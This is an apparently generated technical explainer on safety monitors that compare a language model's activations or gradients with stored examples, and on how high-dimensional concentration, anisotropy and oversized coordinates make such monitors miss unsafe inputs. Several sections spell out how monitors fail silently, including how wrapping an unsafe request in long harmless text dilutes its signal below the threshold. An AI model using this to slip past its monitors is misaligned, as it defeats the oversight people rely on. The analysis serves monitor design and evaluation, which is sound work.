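# How high-dimensional similarity geometry limits safety monitors based on activations and gradients

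## How a monitor compares a model's internal signals with stored examples

A safety monitor runs alongside a large language model and flags requests or replies that look unsafe for a filter or human reviewer to handle. Many monitors work on the text itself. Others use numbers from inside the model, either its activations, which it computes while producing each word, or its gradients, which describe how a slight change in the model's parameters would make a particular reply more or less likely. These monitors commonly store the numbers for cases that people have labelled safe or unsafe, then classify a new case by how close its numbers are to the stored ones.

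A monitor treats each case as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, sometimes billions, and measures closeness using distances or angles. These behave differently in such spaces than in two dimensions. Similarity scores for unrelated cases bunch together, and a few stored examples can be the best match for nearly every case. Two reasonable measures of closeness can also disagree about which cases are unsafe. Any of these problems can make a monitor miss what its designers built it to catch.

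AI companies have begun to rely on their models' internal signals. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such monitors work differently from the ones described below. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, in which a language model turns an activation into a written description and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. This procedure does not compare the activation with stored safe or unsafe examples.

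### Activations and gradients

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The model's layers update this vector one after another, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In current models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it typically holds 3,000 to 8,000 numbers, according to *GAVEL* (2026), a paper on monitoring activations with rules. A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 activations for a prompt of 100 tokens.

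There is some evidence that unsafe requests produce different vectors from normal ones. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations for 400 pairs of normal queries and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) in the last block of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta. The average distance between normal and jailbreak queries was 0.333, against 0.167 among normal queries. These averages don't show how many individual jailbreaks sit among the normal queries. Some of the difference may also come from odd wording, since one of the paper's example attacks ends in an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an attacker has optimised to defeat the model's refusal.

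Activations come free, since the model computes them whenever it processes a prompt. A gradient takes an extra calculation, and it needs something that the prompt does not supply. It lists how much a loss would change if each parameter, one of the internal numbers that training adjusts, moved slightly. The loss measures how improbable the model finds a given piece of text, so somebody has to name the text. Before the model has replied there is no reply to measure, and the designer of the monitor must pick one. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, picked the single word "Sure", the opening of a compliant answer. The loss and the gradient are then

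$$L = -\log p(\text{Sure} \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad g = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_n}\right),$$

where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are the parameters. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. With "Sorry" as the target, the same prompt would have a different loss and a different gradient. Gradients are therefore comparable only if every stored example and every new input gets the same target.

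A full gradient has one coordinate per parameter, or roughly seven billion for a model like Llama-2 7B. Monitors that use gradients either select some of the parameters or process them in pieces.

### From stored examples to a flag

To build a monitor of this kind from activations, a designer first chooses a layer and a token position, or an average over several. *GAVEL* mentions averaging each token's vectors across all layers as a common step. Layers differ in how well they separate safe from unsafe cases. To rank them, Zhou and colleagues average the features of normal inputs and of abnormal inputs at each layer, then measure how closely the two averages point in the same direction. The layers where the directions differ most are the ones worth monitoring. Their detector is a trained classifier, but the ranking would work just as well for a comparison with stored examples. For gradients,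 the designer chooses which parameters to include.

Next the designer runs the labelled examples through the model and stores the resulting vectors. This reference set can be tiny. Xie and colleagues used two safe and two unsafe prompts. If the set contains thousands of conversations, the monitor may store a mean, a set of cluster centres or a fitted probability distribution instead of the individual vectors.

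For each new input, the monitor extracts the same kind of vector from the same place in the model as it did for the stored examples. It computes the vector's similarity to the stored vectors, or its distance from them, and reduces the results to a single score. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor flags the input. This decision depends only on the score, so two inputs with equal scores are treated the same even if they have little in common. The threshold is a policy choice because moving it to catch more unsafe cases also causes more false alarms.

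Monitors differ in which stored examples they use for comparison. GradSafe uses unsafe prompts, and flags a new prompt if its gradient on certain parameters points in nearly the same direction as the average gradient of the stored ones. This suits threats that resemble known threats, but a new kind of unsafe prompt may match none of the stored examples and score as low as a harmless question.

That weakness is the usual argument for measuring distance from safe examples. This method flags anything far from every known safe example, so the designer needs no unsafe data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the weakness can matter. The researchers trained a safety classifier on labelled conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure excluded from its training data. At a threshold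 that flagged 1% of safe conversations, the classifier caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data. Its recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds ranged from 0% to 82.7%, with an average of about 31%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built only from safe data. A sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network, first rewrites each activation as a longer vector that is nearly all zeros. For some of the models studied, 4,096 numbers become 16,384, of which about 100 are non-zero. A clustering algorithm then sorts the safe examples into groups and stores the centre of each. For a new input, the monitor finds the nearest centre, keeps only the coordinates that are most often active in the safe data, and adds up the absolute differences between the input and the centre on those coordinates. If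 the total is large, it flags the input. Any monitor of this kind measures how unusual an input is and uses that as a proxy for danger, so it flags harmless inputs that are unusual and misses unsafe inputs whose vectors lie among the safe ones.

A contrast between the two uses both sets. In GradCoo, the monitor that Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) present in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, each component of the model yields a similarity $s_u$ to the unsafe reference and a similarity $s_s$ to the safe one. The component's score is

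$$s = \frac{s_u}{s_u + s_s},$$

and the monitor averages these over all components before it applies the threshold. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 because GradCoo strips the signs from the gradients first, so neither similarity can be negative. Dividing has a cost, which follows from the formula alone. Similarities of 20 and 10 give a score of 0.67, and so do similarities of 0.02 and 0.01. An input that strongly resembles both references is then indistinguishable from one that resembles neither.

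### Four measures of closeness

Write $x$ for the vector of the new input and $r$ for a stored one. The dot product multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

$$x \cdot r = \sum_i x_i r_i.$$

It grows when the vectors point the same way, and also when either of them gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing it out,

$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\|x\|\,\|r\|},$$

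where $\|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$ is the length of $x$. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\|x - r\|$. It is zero only when the two vectors coincide, and here a small value means a close match.

Take $x = (1, 2, 2)$ and a stored vector $a = (2, 4, 4)$. The dot product is 2 + 8 + 8 = 18. The lengths are 3 and 6, so the cosine similarity is 18/18 = 1, the highest possible value. The Euclidean distance is 3, which is exactly as far as $x$ lies from a vector of zeros. By direction the match is perfect; by distance, $a$ is no better a match than nothing at all. With two more stored vectors, every measure has a different favourite:

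| Stored vector | Dot product with $x$ | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = (2, 4, 4)$ | 18 | **1.00** | 3.00 |
| $b = (2, 2, 1)$ | 8 | 0.89 | **1.41** |
| $c = (20, 0, 0)$ | **20** | 0.33 | 19.21 |

If $a$ were a stored unsafe example and $b$ a safe one, a monitor that used the closest match would flag $x$ under cosine similarity and pass it under Euclidean distance. Which result is right depends on whether vector length carries information about safety in that model, which has to be tested empirically.

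Mahalanobis distance compares $x$ with a whole group of vectors, and it takes into account how the group spreads. With $\mu$ for the group's mean and $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together, the distance is

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

Suppose that safe examples have a standard deviation of 10 along one coordinate and 0.1 along another, and that the two coordinates vary independently. A new input 5 units from the mean on the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, because safe examples often differ from the mean by that much. An input 1 unit from the mean on the second coordinate has a distance of 10. Euclidean distance would rank the first input as farther from the mean. Feng and colleagues apply Mahalanobis distance to the final-layer activations of safe conversations.

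### Counting the misses

An unsafe case that the monitor does not flag is a false negative, or a miss. An engineer can notice some misses in the logs, for example because the score falls just short of the threshold or has a very unusual value. In a silent failure, the score looks ordinary, and nothing in the monitor's output shows that the score is no longer informative. An operator cannot count silent failures from the scores alone and needs a test set in which the unsafe cases are already known.

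Researchers usually summarize such a test with one or two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes how precision (the share of flagged cases that are unsafe) changes with recall (the share of unsafe cases that are flagged) as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe cases in the test set, so the same AUPRC can reflect very different performance on different test sets. Xie and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both test their monitors on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, so random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.44.

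Both areas average over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate uses a single threshold. Feng and colleagues set the threshold $t$ so that exactly 1% of safe test conversations score above it, and report the share of unsafe conversations that score above $t$. The false-positive rate can be expected to stay near 1% only for safe inputs that resemble those test conversations.

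An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two monitors, A and B, each score 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe inputs. Their scores for the safe inputs fall into the same four bands, and only their scores for the unsafe inputs differ.

| Score band | Safe inputs (either monitor) | Unsafe inputs, monitor A | Unsafe inputs, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 5 | 70 |
| High | 90 | 80 | 5 |
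| Middle | 300 | 15 | 5 |
| Low | 600 | 0 | 20 |
| **AUROC** | | **0.92** | **0.84** |
| **Recall at 1% false positives** | | **5%** | **70%** |

For A, an unsafe input in the "high" band scores above 900 of the 1,000 safe inputs and ties with 90. Counting each tie as half, it outranks 94.5% of the safe set. Averaging this figure over all the unsafe inputs gives A an AUROC of 0.92, which would suggest a good monitor. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only ten false alarms, and the highest band already contains ten safe inputs. The threshold therefore has to sit at the bottom of that band, where A catches only 5 of the 100 unsafe inputs. B catches 70, although its AUROC is lower because it ranks a fifth of the unsafe inputs among the most harmless.

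Allowing a 10% false-alarm rate raises A's recall to 85%, but this is less useful in deployment, where unsafe inputs are likely to be far rarer than one in eleven. If a service handles a million inputs and 100 of them are unsafe, a 10% rate means about 100,000 false alarms to find 85 unsafe inputs. Even a 1% rate means about 10,000 false alarms.

Published results show a milder version of the same divergence. Chen and colleagues compared monitors on six models by AUROC and by recall at a 5% false-positive rate. Among the monitors that used no unsafe training data, theirs had the highest AUROC on four models and was a close second on the other two. The ranking by recall was less consistent across models.

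## Why unrelated vectors get nearly the same score in high dimensions

Two random vectors in a plane can meet at any angle, but in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model, they nearly always meet at close to 90 degrees. Their cosine similarity is therefore close to zero. This clustering of scores is called concentration. It determines how high a score must be to indicate that two vectors are related, and how weak an unsafe signal can get before a monitor can no longer detect it.

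### The spread of cosine similarity

Take a stored reference of length 1 and a new vector $x$, also of length 1, that points in a completely random direction. Rotating the coordinate system changes no angles, so the reference may as well lie along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then just $x_1$, the first coordinate of $x$. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square has the same average:

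$$E[x_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the cosine} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred, and 1/64, or 0.0156, in 4,096. When the dimension $d$ is large, the cosines closely follow a normal distribution, so at $d = 4{,}096$ about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.047 and 0.047, or an angle between 87.3 and 92.7 degrees. For random vectors with seven billion coordinates, as many as a full gradient, the standard deviation would be 0.000012.

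A cosine of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in 100 dimensions, where it is one standard deviation above the mean, but very unlikely to arise by chance in 4,096 dimensions, where it is 6.4 standard deviations above.

Real activations do not point in completely random directions. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found average cosines well above zero in some layers of almost every transformer they tested. The calculations here therefore assume that the designer has first subtracted the mean vector from the data.

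### Distances bunch together too

If $x$ and $r$ have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is $2 - 2\cos(x, r)$. Cosines between −0.047 and 0.047 therefore correspond to distances between 1.38 and 1.45, so the farthest of these vectors is only about 5% farther from $r$ than the nearest.

In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a much more general result. Let $D_m$ be the distance between a query and a data point in $m$ dimensions, by any measure of distance. Suppose that for some fixed $p > 0$

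$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \operatorname{var}\!\left(\frac{D_m^{\,p}}{E[D_m^{\,p}]}\right) = 0,$$

which means that the variation in distance becomes negligible next to the average distance. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, the probability that

$$D_{\max} \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, D_{\min}$$

approaches 1, where $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the distances from the query to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of data points. The theorem requires the data points to be independent of one another and of the query. The coordinates can depend on each other, and in one of the paper's examples every coordinate correlates with every other and the distances still converge.

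Distances between points do not converge when all the coordinates are copies of a single number, because the points then lie on a line and adding coordinates only stretches it. The same is true of data confined to a plane, however many coordinates they have. Clusters are another exception. If a query is sure to fall inside a cluster, the points in that cluster really are closer to it than the rest, although they may be hard to tell apart by distance.

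The theorem does not give the rate at which distances converge, so Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from a typical query as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far. The effect was milder in real data. In a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers, 15% of queries had at least half the images within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour.

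Changing the distance measure helps a little. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001), compared the family

$$L_k(x, y) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - y_i|^k\Big)^{1/k},$$

in which $k = 2$ is Euclidean distance and $k = 1$ adds up the absolute differences. For uniformly distributed points, the relative contrast $(D_{\max} - D_{\min})/D_{\min}$ shrinks in proportion to

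$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2k+1)\,d}}.$$

Every $L_k$ distance loses contrast at the same rate as dimension grows, but contrast is higher when $k$ is smaller. Going from $k = 2$ (Euclidean distance) to $k = 1$ raises contrast by 29%, as much as removing 40% of the coordinates would with $k = 2$. In 1,000 trials with ten random points in 100 dimensions, $L_1$ gave more contrast than $L_2$ 98.2% of the time. However, more contrast does not make the nearest points the right ones, and these proofs and trials used points from a single uniform distribution, with no groups to tell apart.

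### The best match among many references

Many monitors compare an input with a whole set of references and keep the highest similarity. Even if the input has nothing to do with any of them, one will be the closest by luck. The probability that a given unrelated reference scores above $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so among $n$ references the expected number above $t$ is about $n e^{-dt^2/2}$. This falls to one at

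$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}.$$

In 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.047 for 100 references, 0.067 for 10,000 and 0.082 for a million. The formula slightly overestimates, since the true average of the best match among 100 references is 0.039.

This growth, though slow, greatly increases false alarms at a fixed threshold. With one reference, a threshold of 0.047, three standard deviations above zero, gives false alarms on about 0.13% of unrelated inputs. With 100 independent references the rate is about 13%, and with 10,000 nearly every unrelated input sets off an alarm. A designer who adds references therefore has to raise the threshold, which lowers recall somewhat. If the references are safe examples, a larger set brings the nearest safe match closer for every unrelated input, including harmful ones. All this assumes that each reference is equally likely to be the best match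 by chance, which is false when a few references are hubs that best match a large share of inputs.

### A weak signal among noise

Concentration is a problem only if the unsafe signal is weak compared with everything else in the vector. Suppose that all unsafe vectors share one direction $s$, and that the rest of each vector is noise $n$ in a random direction of its own. The shared signal holds 5% of the squared length:

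$$x = \sqrt{0.05}\; s + \sqrt{0.95}\; n.$$

The noise parts of two such vectors are nearly perpendicular and add almost nothing to the cosine on average. The signal parts add $\sqrt{0.05} \times \sqrt{0.05} = 0.05$. This expected cosine is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for unrelated vectors, though it would look negligible in two dimensions.

Averaging the references makes the signal stand out more. The signal is the same in each of them and survives the averaging, while the independent noise partly cancels, so that with $m$ references its squared length drops from 0.95 to $0.95/m$. If the signal holds a share $b$ of the new input's squared length, the expected cosine with the average reference is

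$$\frac{\sqrt{0.05\, b}}{\sqrt{0.05 + 0.95/m}}.$$

| References averaged | Input with 5% signal | Input with 1% signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.205 | 0.092 |

Unrelated inputs score 0 ± 0.0156 in every row. In the last column, other text around an unsafe request, such as a long harmless document, dilutes the signal from 5% to 1%.

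GradSafe's reference set contains two unsafe prompts. With two references, a threshold of 0.047 catches about 93% of the undiluted inputs but misses about six out of seven diluted ones, which have an expected score of 0.031. That score does not stand out, since about one in forty unrelated inputs scores at least as high. With 100 references, the same threshold catches nearly all the diluted inputs.

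Averaging also does better here than looking for the best match. With 100 separate references, the best-match threshold has to rise to about 0.066 to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.13%, and the monitor then catches only about a fifth of the diluted inputs.

These gains depend on the references having the same signal and independent noise. If all 100 were about one topic, the topic would remain in the average along with the signal, and harmless questions about it would score high. Mixing different kinds of unsafe case can make the monitor miss unsafe inputs. Suppose the 100 references include ten of each of ten kinds, with signals perpendicular to one another. Averaging then reduces each signal to a tenth of its size, and the expected score of an undiluted unsafe input drops from 0.205 to 0.042, below the threshold. Storing one average per kind would raise it to 0.131, but the designer would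 need to know the kinds in advance and allow for ten comparisons when setting the threshold.

### Effective dimension

Vectors with 4,096 coordinates may vary mostly along a few directions. Unrelated vectors then differ mainly in those directions, and their cosines spread out as they would in a much smaller space.

For independent, centred vectors $x$ and $y$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average squared dot product is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ and the average squared length is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. Here $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing the first by the square of the second gives an approximate value for the average squared cosine, so the place of $d$ in the earlier formulas goes to the effective dimension

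$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If all 4,096 variances are equal, the effective dimension is 4,096. If 25 are equal and the rest are zero, it is 25, and the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$.

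A single dominant direction can lower the effective dimension just as far. If one direction holds 20% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is again about 25. The formula then gives a spread of 0.2, but it assumes that vector lengths are roughly constant. Here they vary, and for normally distributed data the true spread is about 0.16, still ten times the value for 4,096 equal directions. Removing the dominant direction from the comparison would bring the spread back to 0.0156.

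With an effective dimension of 25, the monitor in the worked example catches a few per cent of unsafe inputs at best. The expected scores for unsafe inputs are still 0.069 with two references and 0.205 with 100, but unrelated inputs now score 0 ± 0.2, so three standard deviations is 0.6. Adding references can't fix this, because even a noiseless reference would give an expected score of only $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.224$. The best match among 100 unrelated references averages about 0.5, more than twice the score of a typical unsafe input against the average of 100 references.

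A threshold is therefore valid only for the space in which the designer set it. The threshold of 0.047 would flag about 41% of unrelated inputs at a layer with an effective dimension of 25. The 25 is an example, and a designer has to compute the effective dimension for each model, layer and kind of text.

### Distances inside language models

Measurements in real models show that distances lose contrast, but the number of coordinates does not explain where this happens. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. At each layer, they measured the distance from each prompt's last-token activation to its nearest neighbours among the other prompts, up to the 64th.

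All these distances grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by about the same amount, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, distances of 10 and 12 have a ratio of 1.2, but if both grow by 40, the ratio falls to 1.04. In later layers, the far neighbours moved away slightly faster and some of the contrast returned.

The activations have 4,096 coordinates at every layer of all three models, so width cannot explain the change. Average cosine similarity hardly varied between layers either. An entropy that measures how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions did follow the pattern, rising steeply in the early layers and falling again in the later ones. Effective dimension also rises when variance spreads more evenly, so the result fits the formula above. However, Schulte and Rügamer observed only a correlation and did not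 change the spread to see whether the distances responded.

Estimates of a model's intrinsic dimension are no substitute for $d_{\text{eff}}$ in a formula for the spread of cosines. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the possibly curved surface on which the model's activations lie, and the common estimators compute it from ratios of neighbour distances. These estimates rise in the early layers, but Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in networks of this type, because each layer can stretch distances only by a bounded factor. The published estimates therefore do not track the true intrinsic dimension.

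Real activations also concentrate less tightly than random vectors. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, measured Euclidean distances between the last-layer activations of short text passages in five models. In every model there was a gap between zero and the smallest distances. For Pythia on passages from books, all distances exceeded 15 and only two were below 20. But the distances varied more than those in the paper's comparison sample of random points in 300 dimensions.

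The result was different for the output vectors that represent the models' vocabulary items. Distances between these vectors had a gap near zero in Pythia and OPT, but extended down to zero in OLMo, Mistral and Llama. Concentration therefore depends on the model and on which of its vectors a monitor uses. Neither study compared safe with unsafe text, so they do not show how many unsafe cases a monitor would miss because of concentration.

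### When extra dimensions help

The worked example suggests that monitors should not use as few dimensions as possible. In high dimensions, concentration pushes unrelated scores towards zero, which makes a small similarity easier to detect. A 5% signal is 3.2 standard deviations above the noise in 4,096 dimensions, but only a quarter of one standard deviation above it in 25.

In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used cosine similarity to train a network on a second task only while that task's gradient pointed in roughly the same direction as the main task's. They simulated two cases to answer the objection that high-dimensional gradients are always nearly perpendicular. As the dimension grew, the cosine between two unrelated random vectors dropped quickly to zero, but the cosine between two noisy copies of the same vector rose.

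If the noise in each copy is as strong as the shared vector, the average cosine rises from 1/3 in one dimension towards a limit of 1/2 as dimensions are added. The simulation assumes the most favourable conditions, in which the shared vector has a component in every dimension, so each added coordinate brings signal as well as noise. In practice, Du and colleagues set the threshold at a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02 in their Atari experiments, and for the game Breakout they also needed a long moving average to stop noisy gradients from causing sudden jumps.

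Adding dimensions can make a signal easier or harder to detect, depending on what the added coordinates contain. In a comparison with one reference, the signal is $a\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations above the noise, where $a$ is the signal's share of the vector's squared length. If every coordinate carries its part of the signal, $a$ stays constant and this gap grows like $\sqrt{d}$. If the added coordinates contain only noise, $a$ eventually shrinks like $1/d$ and the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

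In the example, suppose a designer keeps 1,024 of the 4,096 coordinates, and the noise is equally strong in all of them. If the signal lies entirely within those 1,024, its share rises from 5% to 17%, and it goes from 3.2 to 5.6 standard deviations above the noise. If the signal is spread evenly over all 4,096, its share stays at 5%, and it drops to 1.6 standard deviations above the noise.

Outlier detection researchers make the same distinction. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) list distance concentration and irrelevant attributes as separate problems that people often lump together as the "curse of dimensionality". In a tutorial from the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, they tested the two problems separately. They generated 100,000 random points and added an outlier with an unusual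 value in every dimension. The outlier stood out more clearly as the number of dimensions grew, even as the distances between ordinary points concentrated. They then fixed the number of dimensions at 100, varied how many of them held the unusual values, and found that the irrelevant dimensions could hide the outlier.

For a monitor that measures squared distance from the mean in 100 dimensions, an ordinary point with independent normal coordinates scores 100 ± 14, in units of one coordinate's variance. An outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate scores 400. If it is that far out in only five coordinates, its expected score is 115, about one standard deviation above the average for ordinary points. To stand out from the most extreme of 100,000 ordinary points, it would have to be that far out in roughly a quarter of its coordinates.

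Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, add that low contrast and irrelevant coordinates can each occur without the other. They generated data in 100 clusters with up to 640 dimensions. The distance to the nearest point grew much faster than the gap between the nearest and farthest distances, even when every dimension helped to define the clusters. Yet two groups with widely separated centres can become easier to tell apart as more such dimensions are added. Low contrast over a whole reference set is therefore weak evidence that a monitor cannot separate safe from unsafe cases. Zimek and colleagues note in their tutorial that the ranking of outliers often remains good when the score values are unhelpful and a threshold is hard to choose. A monitor with such scores could have a high AUROC and still be difficult to operate.

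If irrelevant coordinates are the main problem, removing them should improve detection. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested this on image classifiers that must recognise pictures of unfamiliar kinds. They trained a network to base each class prediction on a limited subset of its features, then measured the distance from a new picture to its nearest neighbours in the training data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, an ordinary network accepted 47.2% of unfamiliar ones as familiar, compared with 31.3% after the new training. Retraining also changes the features, so using fewer dimensions may account for only part of the gain. The designer of a safety monitor usually can't retrain the language model. Making the subset too small also discarded information that the detector needed.

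Choosing the subset is harder for a safety monitor because different outliers can stand out in different coordinates. If a designer keeps only the coordinates that best separate known unsafe cases from safe ones, the monitor may miss a new kind of attack that stands out only in the discarded coordinates.

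## How shared directions and oversized coordinates distort cosine similarity

Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine near zero, but activations from two unrelated prompts can have a cosine of 0.9 or more. This happens in many language models because all activations share a large common component and a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. Researchers call this effect anisotropy. A designer can correct for it, but some corrections can also remove the signal the monitor needs.

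### A common mean raises every score

Write each activation as $x = m + e$, where $m$ is the same for every input and $e$ is the part that differs. If the $e$ parts of two unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $m$, then

$$\cos(x, y) \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of $e$, or the noise energy. With $\|m\|^2 = 9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, unrelated inputs score 0.9. Two inputs with identical $e$ parts score 1 and two with opposite $e$ parts score 0.8, so everything that distinguishes one input from another has to fit between 0.8 and 1.

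Suppose, as in the earlier example, that unsafe inputs share a signal with 5% of the squared length of $e$. Two unsafe inputs then have an expected cosine of 0.905, compared with 0.900 for unrelated inputs. The common mean makes this difference smaller, but it also reduces the random variation in the scores of unrelated inputs, to a standard deviation of about 0.0017 in 4,096 dimensions. The signal is therefore still about three standard deviations above the baseline.

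Variation in the length of $e$ hides the signal. If one input has a noise energy of 1.2 instead of 1, its cosine with an unrelated reference falls from 0.900 to 0.891, a drop nearly twice the size of the signal. An unsafe input with that noise energy scores 0.897 against an unsafe reference, lower than an ordinary harmless input scores.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures anisotropy in two ways. The first measure is the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs, and the second is the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length. If all the vectors are about equally long, the square of the second measure equals the first. In the example, the second measure is $3/\sqrt{10} = 0.95$, and its square is 0.9.

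Measured baseline cosines differ widely. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in 21 base models, at the layers where each model's representations of different languages overlap most. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last-token activations of different prompts and found about 0.8 for Pythia but only about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral.

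The baseline cosine similarity also depends on which vector the monitor reads. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999 for their final states and 0.453 for vectors averaged over all tokens.

The baseline cosine can be low even without any correction. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures cosine similarity to a direction learned from labelled data instead of to a stored activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, benign prompts had an average cosine near zero with this direction, while harmful ones reached about 0.4 or more in late layers. Unlike a raw stored activation, which contains the common mean, a learned direction can be nearly perpendicular to it.

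### A few coordinates can supply most of the cosine

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_i \frac{x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They studied four transformers with 768 coordinates each. In the most anisotropic layers, one to three "rogue dimensions" accounted for most of the average cosine similarity. They then removed the largest contributors and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones.

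| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without the top one | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |

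Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector, has no such coordinates. The GPT-2 row shows that a coordinate's share of the average cosine is a poor guide to its effect on which pairs look similar. The largest coordinate supplies 76% of the average, but it acts mostly as a constant that raises the baseline, and the other 767 coordinates still explain 82% of the variation between pairs. Without the top three, that figure falls to 23%, because large coordinates that vary determine which pairs look similar.

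The rogue dimensions affected the models' predictions much less than they affected cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input, so a monitor that uses cosine similarity on such activations may compare punctuation and position more than content.

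### Where the oversized values come from

An early explanation of anisotropy was that training pushes the vectors of rare words in a common direction. Godey and colleagues also found anisotropy in models that read characters or bytes, and in transformers for speech and images, so rare words cannot be the only cause. During BERT's training, the vectors that attention uses to match tokens drifted along shared directions as attention focused more sharply on particular tokens.

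Other researchers studied the oversized coordinates separately, and by 2024 they were calling the extreme cases "massive activations". *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as near-constant values at fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters.

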